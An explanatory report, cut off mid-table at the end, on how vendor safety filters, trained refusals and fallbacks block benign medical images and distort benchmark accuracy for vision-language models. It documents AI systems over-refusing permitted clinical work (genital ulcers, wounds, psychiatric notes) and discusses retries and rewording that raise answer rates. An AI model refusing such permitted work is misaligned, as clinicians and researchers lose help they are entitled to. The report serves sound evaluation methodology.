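# Safety filters that block harmless medical images, and what they do to comparisons between AI models

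## Blocked medical images and the accuracy figure they change

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes an image and text and answers in text. Given a photograph of a mole and the question "What is the most likely diagnosis?", it may answer with a diagnosis, a description or a list of possibilities. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are examples. Medical researchers test these models on skin photographs, pathology slides and scans, and publish the share of questions each model got right.

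AI vendors use safety filters to block dangerous or indecent requests, but these filters sometimes block harmless medical images too. When this happens during a test, the researcher has no answer to score. Some researchers exclude these questions, some count them as errors, and some resend them in the hope of an answer. This choice can change a model's published accuracy by many percentage points, and it can change which of two models scores higher.

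### How a test on medical images works

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an answer key. In a medical image benchmark, each item pairs a question with one or more images. Several questions may use the same image, so a filter that blocks one image can block every item that uses it.

For a multiple-choice item, a program compares the model's letter with the one in the answer key. For an open question ("Which organ is enlarged?"), the program searches the model's text for the key's short answer, or a second language model judges whether the response matches the key. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of items, and there is only one way to calculate it if the model answers every item.

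Researchers cannot download the leading commercial models, so they use them through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The researcher's program sends a question along with an image, which is either encoded as a long string of characters or given as a link. The vendor's computers run the model and return a structured record containing the answer and labels such as the name of the model that wrote it and the reason it stopped writing. The same model may be available through several access routes. Those named in *Vision*, Anthropic's guide to image input, include the company's own app, its API and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On every route, a company controls what happens between the request and the reply. It may shrink a large image, run safety checks on it or hand the request to another model, and the researcher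 sees only what comes back.

### What counts as a block

A block is any case in which safety measures leave a test item without an answer from the model under test. The cause may be a content filter, a classifier separate from the model that checks inputs or outputs and can stop them. It may also be a trained refusal, in which the model itself declines to help because it was trained to turn down requests of that sort. Commercial systems often combine several such checks. Anthropic distinguishes its classifiers' blocks from the model's own refusals in the *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, though its API labels both "refusal".

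Two kinds of block can look like answers. In a truncation, a safety measure stops an answer that has already begun, so the researcher receives a fragment that may or may not contain a diagnosis. Anthropic advises developers in *Refusals and fallback* to treat any such fragment as incomplete and discard it. In a fallback, the system sends the flagged request to a different, usually weaker, model. The researcher gets a complete and perhaps correct answer, but it doesn't come from the model being tested, so the item still counts as a block for that model.

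A server error or an exceeded rate limit is not a block, since no safety measure caused it. An abstention, in which the model says it cannot tell from the image, is not a block either. Research on abstention is known as selective prediction. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) uses a typical set-up, in which the system scores its confidence in its own prediction and gives the prediction only if the score meets a threshold. A content filter instead measures how closely the request resembles material that the vendor wants to stop. A blurred chest X-ray may deserve an abstention, whereas a filter may block a photograph of a genital rash even if it is perfectly sharp. The two can be hard to distinguish in practice, because a response like "I'm unable to interpret this image" could be either.

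### Why "benign" has to be established

Over-refusal is the blocking of a harmless request that the vendor's own rules allow. Published definitions differ slightly. *OR-Bench* (2024), a collection of test prompts for language models, includes any refusal to give a helpful response where a safe and plausible answer is possible. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which requires a query that sounds harmful but is benign. A common example, which appears in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is the question of how to kill a Python process, where "kill" means stopping a program.

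The narrower definition fits medical images badly because a question such as "What does this slide show?" does not sound harmful. If a filter blocks it, the trigger may be something in the picture that a reader could not guess from the question. The broader definition is more useful here, with the condition about the vendor's rules added. If a vendor openly forbids a use, a filter that blocks it is applying a restriction of the product and has not made a mistake, even if the researcher thinks the restriction is a poor one.

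A "benign" clinical image is lawful, de-identified and accompanied by an ordinary clinical question. Lawful means the researcher may legally hold the image and send it to an outside company. De-identified means it shows no name, hospital number or recognisable face. An ordinary clinical question is one a doctor would ask a colleague about the same image, such as what something is, where it is or how severe it looks.

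Whether a test item is harmless depends on both the image and the question, so an image isn't harmless just because it comes from a medical dataset. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of over-refusal in vision-language models, pairs the harmless instruction "Describe this image" with pictures for which a direct answer may be unsafe. Similarly, an innocuous portrait from a dermatology archive is no longer a benign item when the question asks who the patient is. Even items written to be harmless need checking. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) instructs its judge to check each prompt from workers hired to write harmless requests that would trigger refusals, because some might be harmful.

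Vendors' rules also need checking. Anthropic does not process explicit images that violate its usage policy, and its models refuse to name people in pictures. OpenAI requires that image use comply with its usage policies. Both companies warn that their models are not suited to interpreting specialised scans such as CTs, but they give this warning because of reliability and do not ban such use, so a block on a CT slice could still be an over-refusal. Google is stricter in one respect, because its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid using the service in clinical practice or to provide medical advice. That clause seems not to cover a test on archived pictures, since nobody is being treated, but it might cover a trial on a working ward.

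Without this check, a count of over-refusals will include some blocks that the vendor intended and announced. Many over-refusals may remain even after the check. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that beneficial life sciences work can trigger its biology classifier, and tells users it is working towards "fewer false positives than there are today".

### One test, two scores

Suppose a benchmark has 100 images with one question each. Safety measures block 20 of the images, and the model answers the questions about the other 80, getting 60 right. Its accuracy is 75% if we count only the questions it answered and 60% if we count all 100. The third figure to report is the share of images blocked, 20%.

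| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | items answered ÷ all items | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% |
| Answered-only accuracy | correct answers ÷ items answered | 60 ÷ 80 = 75% |
| All-items accuracy | correct answers ÷ all items | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% |

Neither accuracy contains an arithmetical error. They differ because the first leaves the 20 blocked items out of the denominator and the second keeps them in, so that a block counts as a miss. A simple identity connects the three:

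all-items accuracy = coverage × answered-only accuracy

or, in the example, 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. Anyone who has two of the figures can recover the third. A paper that gives only "accuracy: 75%" has left its readers unable to do so.

These quantities also go by other names. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) call the all-items figure "raw accuracy" and the answered-only figure "scored-subset accuracy". *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), which is about diagnosing rare diseases, defines "selective accuracy" by the same formula as answered-only accuracy. Work on abstention often reports "risk" instead, which *Selective "Selective Prediction"* (2024) defines as the error rate on the questions answered, or 25% in the example.

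The formulas borrowed from selective prediction assume that the system skips the cases in which it has least confidence. If its confidence scores are any good, accuracy on the remaining cases should rise. A safety filter does not choose items that way. It may remove images that the model would have read easily, in which case 75% understates what the model could have scored on the full set, or it may remove hard ones, in which case 75% overstates it. Blocking that affects some kinds of item more than others is called selective blocking, and it cannot be detected from the three figures above. The choice of denominator depends partly on what the blocked items were.

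### Models on the researcher's own machine

Some developers publish a vision-language model's weights (the numbers that training produced), and a hospital or university can then run the model on its own computers. Images sent to the model don't pass through a vendor's system, so no vendor's content filter can block them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, which accompanies a family of open-weight language models, warns that developers may have to add their own safeguards to replicate the system-level protections that OpenAI builds into its API and products.

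Models run locally can still refuse, because refusals learned in training are part of the weights. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports that safety training that makes a model reject more toxic prompts can also make it reject more prompts that only look toxic. An open model is free of outside filters only if the researcher runs it locally, since a company that hosts the same weights as a paid service may add its own filter.

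This difference in exposure can change the result of a comparison. Suppose a local model answers all 100 questions from the example and gets 68 right. Its accuracy is 68% by either method, but the commercial model is seven points ahead of it on answered-only accuracy and eight points behind on all-items accuracy. A headline about whether open models have overtaken commercial ones at reading medical images could therefore depend entirely on how the evaluators scored 20 blocked images.

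### What the model can do, and what the user gets

Whether those 20 pictures should count against the commercial model depends on what the benchmark is for. It may be meant to measure how well the model can read skin photographs when nothing stops it from answering, in which case its score on a blocked picture is unknown. Or it may be meant to test whether a dermatologist who sends a photograph to the service today would get a correct answer. A blocked picture then counts as a failure, because the dermatologist gets no answer, however well the model would have read the picture.

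Official guidance asks evaluators to define their objective before they start testing. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards institute, introduces a draft guide whose first group of practices covers defining objectives and selecting benchmarks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more detail. It is a guide from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on the science of AI evaluation. The guide says that an evaluator who wants the upper bound of a model's ability may need to adjust the prompts over successive runs to reduce refusals, while one who wants to know how useful a model is in a customer-facing application should stay close to the conditions of real use. In either case, NAAIMES asks evaluators to record whether the safeguards were on and to justify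 that choice in terms of the objective.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 includes safety classifiers that can decline certain requests, and Mythos 5 does not. A researcher who tests Fable 5 therefore tests the model and its classifiers together, and a score over all items doesn't distinguish images the model misread from images a classifier blocked.

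A product test also has to specify the product narrowly. Anthropic tells users that most queries its safeguards block on Fable 5 may instead receive a response from its next-most-capable model. On the API, this fallback runs only if the developer turns it on. The same photograph could therefore get a diagnosis with the fallback on and an empty refusal with it off. The fallback model's answer should count in a test of the service as a whole, because users receive it, but not in a test of Fable 5's own ability to read the picture.

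## Where a commercial system stops an image, and why clinical images set it off

Suppose a researcher sends a vision-language model a sharp, de-identified photograph of an ulcer on a man's penis and asks, "What is the most likely diagnosis, and which organism causes it?" A doctor would consider syphilis one of the most likely diagnoses. But an input filter may block the request, the model may decline to answer because it was trained to be cautious, or an output filter may block the answer. The system may also send a flagged request to a different model. Vendors combine these measures differently, and each measure appears differently in the researcher's records.

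### From the request to the reply

The input filter classifies the photograph and the question before the researcher gets any answer. On Azure, where Microsoft offers OpenAI's models, a flagged prompt produces an HTTP 400 (bad request) error. Anthropic instead returns a successful response with no content and the stop reason "refusal", often with a category such as "bio". A script that counts only errors would miss this refusal. The checks on Anthropic's Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A lab report attached to the photograph could therefore cause a block that the photograph alone would not.

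If the request gets through, the model may still refuse to answer. A trained refusal is ordinary text, such as "I can't help with images of this kind," and is unlikely to trigger an output filter. On Azure, a response that passes the filters ends with the finish reason "stop" or "length", so a refusal is recorded the same way as a diagnosis and can be identified only by its wording.

Some vendors also place a check inside the model. The news article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes one that screens Claude Opus 5 for cybersecurity risks. A probe reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a request) and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which evaluates the input and output.

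The output filter examines the answer. In this example, a good answer would name a sexually transmitted infection and describe a lesion on the genitals, so the filter could block the text even though the photograph had passed. Azure labels a blocked response "content_filter" and usually returns no text. If the answer is streaming, or arriving in pieces, it stops when the classifier detects a problem, and the researcher gets only part of it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes similar classifiers for Claude 4 and later models.

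When a safety filter blocks a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the app automatically reruns it on an Opus model, unless the user has turned this fallback off. The app shows a notice and labels the response with that model's name. It then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. A researcher who pastes 20 photographs into one conversation may therefore be testing Fable on the first few and Opus on the rest.

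| Stage | What it examines | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The image, the question and sometimes attached files | An error, or an empty response with a refusal label |
| Trained refusal | The same material, as the model interprets it | Ordinary text that declines to help |
| Output filter | The model's answer | No text, or an answer that breaks off |
| Fallback | A request that a classifier has flagged | A full answer from another model, with a label |

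If Azure's filter is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the request complete without filtering and adds an error message to the record. The same photograph could therefore be blocked one day and get through the next without anyone changing a setting.

### Microsoft's four categories and four levels

Azure's filter sorts content into four harm categories (hate, sexual, violence and self-harm) and gives each a severity of safe, low, medium or high. Microsoft publishes examples for images, and several of them describe things that doctors photograph. The hate category matters least here, since Microsoft lists neutral medical imagery as safe. The other three contain these examples, among others:

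| Severity | Sexual | Violence | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Non-sexual nudity, sexual wellness | Wounds, scars and surgical treatment | Accidental injury, low body fat |
| Low | Nudity in artwork | Light injury | Scars, self-harm injury in recovery, emaciated people |
| Medium | Erotic or pornographic scenes without visible penetration | Autopsy, physical abuse | Autopsy |
| High | Explicit, detailed depictions of sexual organs | Graphic injuries, dismemberment | Self-harm acts, suicide |

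By default, the filter blocks prompts and answers with content rated medium or high in any of the four categories, according to *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*, a page on Microsoft's Learn site. If it works as described, it should allow an image of a surgical wound but block an autopsy photograph.

The penile ulcer is harder to rate. The picture shows non-sexual nudity, which Microsoft rates safe, but it also shows a sexual organ in detail, which fits the wording for high. An open fracture is hard to rate for the same reason, since it is both a wound and a graphic injury. The two plausible ratings for such pictures are at opposite ends of the scale, so a classifier that misrates one may be off by three levels.

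This limits what a customer can achieve by changing the settings. Any customer can choose to block content rated low, medium or high, only medium or high, or only high, with separate settings for prompts and answers. All of these options block a harmless picture that the filter has rated high. Two other options would let it through, but both need Microsoft's approval. "No filters" turns filtering off, and "annotate only" reports the ratings without blocking anything, which would suit an evaluator. According to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, only "managed customers" can apply, and it is not currently possible to become one.

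Users have described such blocks on support forums, although nobody else can check the pictures. Hungry Scripter (2025), in *Azure OpenAI False Positive Content Filter Issue When Parsing PDFs with Images*, reported that Azure had repeatedly rejected a page containing a family photograph. The error message listed sexual severity as "high" and the other three categories as safe. In *ResponsibleAIPolicyViolation Error due to particular prompt and image passed*, a developer building an app to detect abuse and injury in pictures reported that Azure's filter blocked pictures of abuse as high-severity violence.

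### Google's settings, and the part that stays on

Google's adjustable safety filters for the Gemini API are off by default on Gemini 2.5 and later, which Google justifies by the model's "inherent safety". Google's *Safety settings* lists five adjustable categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks (attempts to get round the safety measures). For each category, a developer can block content whose probability of being unsafe is high, at least medium, or at least low.

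These ratings measure probability, whereas Azure's measure severity. A mild picture can be blocked because the classifier rates it as very likely to be harmful, while a more disturbing one with a lower probability rating gets through. On Google Cloud, the company's other main route for developers, the default method uses both probability and severity, and a high score on either can cause a block once the developer has turned the filter on. Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers that route, lists the default for recent models as "Off" in one place and "block medium and above" in another, so it is safer for evaluators to set the value explicitly. Google also states there that it does not update the adjustable filters for a model version it has already released, which should help anyone repeating a test.

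Some protections cannot be turned off. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* gives protections against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as examples, and says they apply to all prompts and responses. On Google Cloud, the label "PROHIBITED_CONTENT" usually means a filter suspected child sexual abuse material. Another fixed filter blocks answers that contain sensitive personal information, so a model could trigger it by repeating a patient's name from the corner of a scan.

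With the default settings, no adjustable filter should stop the photograph of the ulcer, so any block would have to come from the model's training or a fixed protection. None of the five adjustable categories covers gore, yet in *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), a study of emotional images, Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked images of severe lacerations as well as nudity.

### OpenAI's scores

OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model, separate from the GPT models, that scores text and images but doesn't block them. A developer can send it a picture directly or request scores alongside a GPT answer, which the GPT model still generates normally. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as "an automatic blocking decision". If a hospital's app blocks a picture because of these scores, the app's developer chose the threshold.

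Six of the model's categories apply to images: sexual content, violence, graphic violence and three kinds of self-harm content. Clinical pictures fit some of these definitions but not others. "Sexual" means content meant to arouse and excludes sex education and wellness, so a photograph of a genital ulcer should fall outside it. "Violence" includes any depiction of "physical injury" and states no exception for medicine, so even a perfect classifier would flag a photograph of a laceration in an emergency department.

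The category for sexual content involving minors works only on text. OpenAI has a separate classifier for images, which only approved organisations can use, and tells developers not to send suspected abuse material to the general model.

OpenAI publishes little about how well its image scores work. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports performance on text for 13 categories but gives no figures for images. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) provides one outside check. Two people labelled 400 AI-generated images as safe or unsafe, settling disagreements by discussion. OpenAI's moderation tool agreed with their labels on 89.2% of the images, compared with 59.0% for an older checker built for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Because the test used only generated images, it is only weak evidence of how often the tool would flag real clinical ones.

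### What clinical pictures have in common with forbidden ones

Vendors rarely publish the detailed rules behind their image filters, but academic researchers who build similar filters do. Their rules show that the images these filters are meant to block closely resemble clinical photographs.

Bare skin is the most obvious overlap between clinical images and the images that filters block. *SafeVision* (2025), a system for screening images, has one class for women's breasts and another for adult sex organs. Both classes include pictures where the body part is pixelated, so obscuring the area might not get a picture past a filter with similar rules, and it would hide what a dermatologist needs to see. Hospitals make a similar distinction for privacy reasons. *Special Challenges of Sensitive Images*, a white paper on hospital imaging, treats photographs of body parts normally covered by underwear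 as sensitive, and suggests that mammograms and pelvic X-rays may count too.

Blood and damaged tissue can also trigger a filter. SafeVision's "grotesque" class includes scars, accident injuries, deformities and decaying wounds. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which tests whether filters can adapt to different policies, has a trigger for visually disturbing tissue that covers skin ulceration, "severe dermatological conditions" and internal organs. That would include much of a dermatology textbook and most surgical photographs. Whether PolicyShiftGuard's exemption for medical and educational images applies depends on the policy in force. A filter also has to recognise the medical context from what it receives, and a close-up of an ulcer doesn't show a white coat or hospital bed that would indicate a clinical setting.

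Images of children's bodies are probably the hardest case. Paediatricians photograph nappy rash, birthmarks and genital abnormalities, and a filter for child abuse material has to classify a picture of an undressed child with little other information. Vendors do not let customers change this filter, including evaluators whose paediatric images trigger it.

The last overlap is in the wording of the questions. Pathology slides and scans seldom look indecent, but questions about them may mention viruses, toxins or bacterial cultures. "Which organism causes it?" is a routine question in infectious disease, but it also uses the kind of vocabulary that a filter against biological weapons has to check. An evaluator could therefore see a harmless slide blocked because of the question that came with it.

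### Tests of image classifiers

The best-known test on a medical picture comes from The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), for which two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through image classifiers that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sold to other businesses. Some of the photographs came from the US National Cancer Institute and demonstrated a clinical breast examination. Google's tool gave one of these its highest score for "raciness", Microsoft's classified it as "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence, and Amazon's labelled it explicit nudity.

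The journalists also tested what the tools were responding to. Gianluca Mauro, one of the two, posed bare-chested in long trousers, and Microsoft's tool scored him below 22% for raciness. The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra, and was 99% when the bra was held beside him. The tool seems to have learned to associate bras with racy pictures, regardless of who is wearing them.

Google replied that it was still improving its classifiers. Microsoft's head of responsible AI said that initial results did not suggest a higher false-positive rate for women. Amazon said that its tool only returned labels for human moderators to evaluate.

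*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three nudity classifiers more systematically. The classifiers misclassified women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities, and made more mistakes on people with lighter skin and on younger people. In a dermatology archive, such errors would affect some groups of patients more than others.

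Colour may also help set off the filter. In *False positives*, Dolfik complained that an openly available nudity classifier reacted to red tones. Someone from the organisation that made the classifier replied that flesh tones trigger false positives "for obvious reasons".

These tests are historical evidence, and none of the tools is known to filter images for a current vision-language model. The Guardian's medical example is also a single demonstration. Still, the tests show how a classifier can work well on ordinary pictures and badly on pictures of bodies.

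### How a 1% error rate becomes 30%

A filter's false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, so it depends on which harmless items are tested. *KidsNanny* (2026), which describes a child-protection filter, ran several classifiers on 11,685 photographs from a collection designed to exclude people. Each classifier passed about 99% of them, which leaves roughly 117 false alarms. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three other classifiers on artworks, all of which it treated as safe. Their false-positive rates ranged from 21.5% to 47.9% on a set of censored art and from 7.44% to 35.8% on nudes from the WikiArt collection.

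These results came from different classifiers, but a single one could easily produce both. Suppose a filter screens 10,000 images from a vendor's general traffic. Of these, 200 are harmful, 50 are clinical photographs of skin, and the other 9,750 are harmless pictures of pets, receipts, holidays and so on. The filter catches 95% of the harmful images, but it wrongly flags 30% of the clinical ones and 0.8% of the rest.

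| Type of image | Number | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 200 | 95% | 190 |
| Clinical skin photographs | 50 | 30% | 15 |
| Other harmless images | 9,750 | 0.8% | 78 |

The filter flags 93 of the 9,800 harmless images, a false-positive rate of just under 1%. About two-thirds of its flags are correct (190 of 283). A vendor might reasonably be pleased with that. A researcher then sends the same filter 1,000 harmless clinical skin photographs, and it wrongly flags 300 of them.

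In general, if clinical images make up a share *w* of all harmless traffic, then

overall false-positive rate = *w* × (rate on clinical images) + (1 − *w*) × (rate on everything else)

When *w* is tiny, as in the example, where it is about 0.5%, the first term is close to zero. If the filter blocked all 50 clinical photographs instead of 15, the overall rate would rise only from 0.9% to 1.3%. A filter can therefore block every clinical skin photograph it receives and still have a low overall rate, so an evaluator can't use the vendor's general figure to predict how many items a medical benchmark will lose.

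### The biology filter on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's own figures for Claude Fable 5 show the same effect. When Anthropic launched the model on June 9, 2026, it reported that the new safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and announced that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8. In August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) stated that Anthropic had intentionally launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked". The safeguards can block almost all biology queries and still trigger in few sessions because most people who use Fable 5 are not asking about biology.

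The breadth was a design choice. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set the model's cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably benign. The company calls this band of requests a "safety margin" and says it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The August post applies the same idea to biology.

Anthropic gives several reasons. It judges that Fable 5 could give "significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon. Harmful and beneficial requests can also look alike, so a malicious user can present dangerous work as ordinary research. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic also says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release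 by weeks or months.

The company has since narrowed the filter by rewriting the classifier's rules, with advice from outside experts, and retraining it. According to the August post, this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests across its products. Users should now see far fewer fallbacks on everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means, and clinicians should get more help from Fable 5 itself. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, now Opus 5.

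Anthropic updated the classifier on August 6 in its own apps and on its developer platform, with Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "to follow". For a while, two laboratories could have tested the same model in the same week but encountered different filters because they accessed it through different platforms. A published score for "Claude Fable 5" from that summer is therefore hard to interpret without the test date and the platform, which show which version of the filter was in use.

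As of September 2026, Anthropic says biology is among the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest, and gives this as a reason for charging for blocks in these categories even when the user receives no output. It gives no figures. The base-rate problem applies here too, since the rate could be low across all of Anthropic's traffic but high for questions about infectious disease.

### What a mistake costs in each direction

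A filter can make two kinds of mistake, and the vendors' case for caution rests on how unequal they are. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the cost of answering a harmful request and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Answering has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *B*. Blocking is the cheaper choice whenever

*p* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

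If missing a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold for blocking is about a 0.01% chance that the request is harmful. A vendor who accepts those numbers should block a request with a 1 in 5,000 chance of being harmful, even though it is 99.98% likely to be harmless. Anthropic doesn't publish such a calculation, but it makes a similar argument when it says that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

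The argument is strong for requests that could help someone make a weapon, but much weaker for the ulcer photograph. Identifying syphilis from a picture brings nobody closer to a biological weapon, so *H* is small, and Anthropic seems to accept this for everyday health questions in its August update. If a nudity filter misses a picture of an adult, the model usually just describes a naked body in text, which is embarrassing at worst. If a filter against child abuse material misses something, the harm could be very serious, and few people would want the vendor to take that risk. A single level of caution for all clinical images would therefore be hard to defend.

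False blocks also cause harm, mainly to users. Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, described a transcription service for psychiatrists whose notes Azure kept blocking because of phrases such as "no self-injury intentions". Doctors have to record such phrases, and Müller wrote that the company would have to change providers if the blocks continued. A moderator on Microsoft's forum replied that the self-harm filters are "intentionally conservative" because the system cannot reliably distinguish a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent. The moderator added that Microsoft grants narrow exceptions for tightly controlled clinical settings, but only with documented safeguards.

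Falling back to Opus makes a false block less harmful for most users. Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than an outright refusal, and that is surely right for a doctor who wants a second opinion on a rash.

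## Setting up a test run and recording every outcome

A researcher comparing Fable and Opus has to know when Opus answered in place of Fable. Whether the records show this depends on choices the researcher makes before sending the first image: the access route, the filter settings, the wording of the question, the rule for retries and the information to save. Each choice can change how many items a model answers. A researcher who makes one of these choices after seeing the results may favour the model they hoped would win, even unintentionally.

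### Access route

An evaluator who wants to find out what ordinary users get should test the consumer app. This is laborious because someone has to paste in every image and copy out every reply. The app may also add its own material. Anthropic's checks on Fable cover the user's saved memory as well as the message, so two testers with different accounts could get different results from the same photograph.

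An API suits most benchmarks better than an app because a program can send thousands of items under the same conditions and save the labels returned with each reply. But the results may not hold for the app. Anthropic, for instance, turns on fallback by default there.

If a hospital has a contract with only one cloud company, that company's service is the one worth testing. Some researchers go through an intermediary instead. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, studied how 16 models word their refusals and reached all of them through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many vendors. This saves programming but puts another company between the researcher and the model.

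How a researcher submits requests also matters. Anthropic lets developers submit many requests together as a batch, but a refused item in a batch comes back with the result "succeeded", and Anthropic's automatic fallback doesn't work in batches. A researcher who switches from single requests to batches halfway through has run two different tests, so the submission method needs to stay the same throughout.

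### Filter and fallback settings

Where a vendor lets customers adjust its filter, the evaluator can keep the default or choose the least restrictive setting that any customer may use. The default shows what most customers experience, while the least restrictive setting comes closer to measuring what the model can do.

An evaluator can't give every vendor's filter the same setting, because Azure's levels describe severity and Google's describe probability. But the evaluator can apply the same rule to all of them, such as using each vendor's default. Whatever the rule, the program should set each value explicitly and save it, since a default can change without the evaluator noticing.

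Fallback should be off in a test of one model's ability and on in a test of the service. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, shows how much the handling of blocked and diverted items affected early scores for Fable 5. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy was either 93.18% (second place) or 55.56% (94th place), depending on that handling. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall pass rate of 22.0% therefore combines results from two models.

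If fallback is on, each item should start a new conversation, on the API as well as in the app. After a fallback, Anthropic's API can send later requests in the same conversation to the fallback model for about an hour without trying Fable first.

### The wording of the question

A bare question such as "What is the most likely diagnosis?" tests how well the model reads the image. Adding the patient's age, symptoms and history makes the test more like clinical practice, where doctors usually know something about the patient before they look at an image. The added text may also affect how the safety measures respond, either by showing that the request is medical or by including a word that triggers a filter.

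Either version is defensible, as long as every model gets the same one. A researcher can run a pilot, preferably on items that won't count towards the final score, to find confusing instructions or a badly specified answer format. The wording should stay fixed after that.

To test whether wording affects blocking, a researcher should treat a second wording as a separate condition with its own results. Okonkwo and colleagues did this with text descriptions of rare diseases. Their main prompt gave the model the role of a clinical decision support system, and Fable 5 refused 1,115 items. They sent all of these again in plainer wording without the role, and the model answered 104. They reported those answers separately and left the main results unchanged.

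Rewriting each blocked question until it gets an answer would be a poor substitute, because the models would end up answering different questions and the researcher might be working around a safeguard that the vendor intended.

### Retries

Technical failures are easy to handle. If the server was busy or the connection dropped, the program should retry the request, up to a limit fixed in advance.

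Refusals are harder. A model's replies vary somewhat from one attempt to the next, so it may refuse an image once and answer the same question a minute later. A real user might well ask again. But each retry gives the model another chance to raise its coverage. If a model has a probability *q* of answering on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it answers at least once in *k* attempts is

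1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

A model that answers 30% of the time on the first attempt would answer 66% of the time within three attempts, so retries alone would more than double its coverage.

In practice the attempts may not be independent. Anthropic warns developers that resending a refused request to the same model usually leads to another refusal. The same retry rule may therefore make little difference for a model whose blocks come from a consistent classifier but a large difference for one whose trained refusals vary.

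The safest rule is to score the first attempt. A researcher who also wants to measure variation can send every item three times, including those the model answered on the first attempt, and save each reply separately. If the study retries only the refusals, it should report coverage after both the first and last attempts.

Testing software may already contain a retry rule. In Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one ready-made agent retries a refusal three times by default and another doesn't retry at all, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

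### How retries and context affected GPT-4V

*A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced PathChat, a vision-language model for pathologists, and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4V. In February 2024, the researchers sent 52 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4V. Each had a picture of stained tissue from a public archive and ten possible diagnoses. GPT-4V sometimes replied that it could not interpret the image and recommended a medical professional. When it obviously refused, the researchers resent the same query, making up to three attempts in total.

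They ran the test with the image alone and then with a short clinical summary of details such as the patient's age, sex and symptoms. They counted a question as wrong if GPT-4V never answered it, but also compared the models on only the questions it did answer.

| GPT-4V on 52 pathology questions | Image only | Image with clinical context |
|---|---|---|
| Answered within three attempts | 28 | 47 |
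| Correct | 13 | 33 |
| All-items accuracy | 25% | 63.5% |
| Answered-only accuracy | 46% | 70% |

The context raised GPT-4V's all-items accuracy by 38.5 percentage points. PathChat, which ran on the researchers' own computers, gained only 11.6 points on the same cases. GPT-4V also answered 19 more questions once it had the patient's history, so its larger gain doesn't by itself show that it made much better use of that history. If its coverage had risen and its accuracy on answered questions had stayed at 46%, its all-items accuracy would have gone from 25% to 42%, which accounts for 17 of the 38.5 points. If we instead change accuracy first and coverage second, coverage accounts for 26 points. The split is rough because there are differences between the 28 questions GPT-4V answered without the history and the 47 it answered with the history, but roughly half of the gain came from fewer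 refusals.

The retries make the result harder to apply to practice. The counts of 28 and 47 include second and third attempts, so a pathologist who asked only once might have received fewer answers. The study also included 260 open-ended questions, and GPT-4V refused 38 of them under the same rule. The pathologists who ranked the replies received those refusals without being told which model each reply came from.

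GPT-4V is long out of date, and these figures don't describe OpenAI's current models. But the same problem of interpretation would arise with any model that refuses more often in one condition than another.

### What to log

A program that saves only the final score loses the individual outcomes. By default, Inspect scores a refusal like any other output. The refusal typically gets a zero, which UK AISI describes as "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Inspect can instead record each refusal as an error, but the first error then stops the whole evaluation unless the researcher also sets it to continue after errors.

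The log should contain at least these fields for every attempt:

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Item, image and attempt number | Separates first attempts from retries |
| Date and time, with time zone | Links the reply to the filter in use at that moment |
| Access route and settings | Allows someone else to repeat the test |
| Model requested and model reported | Reveals a fallback |
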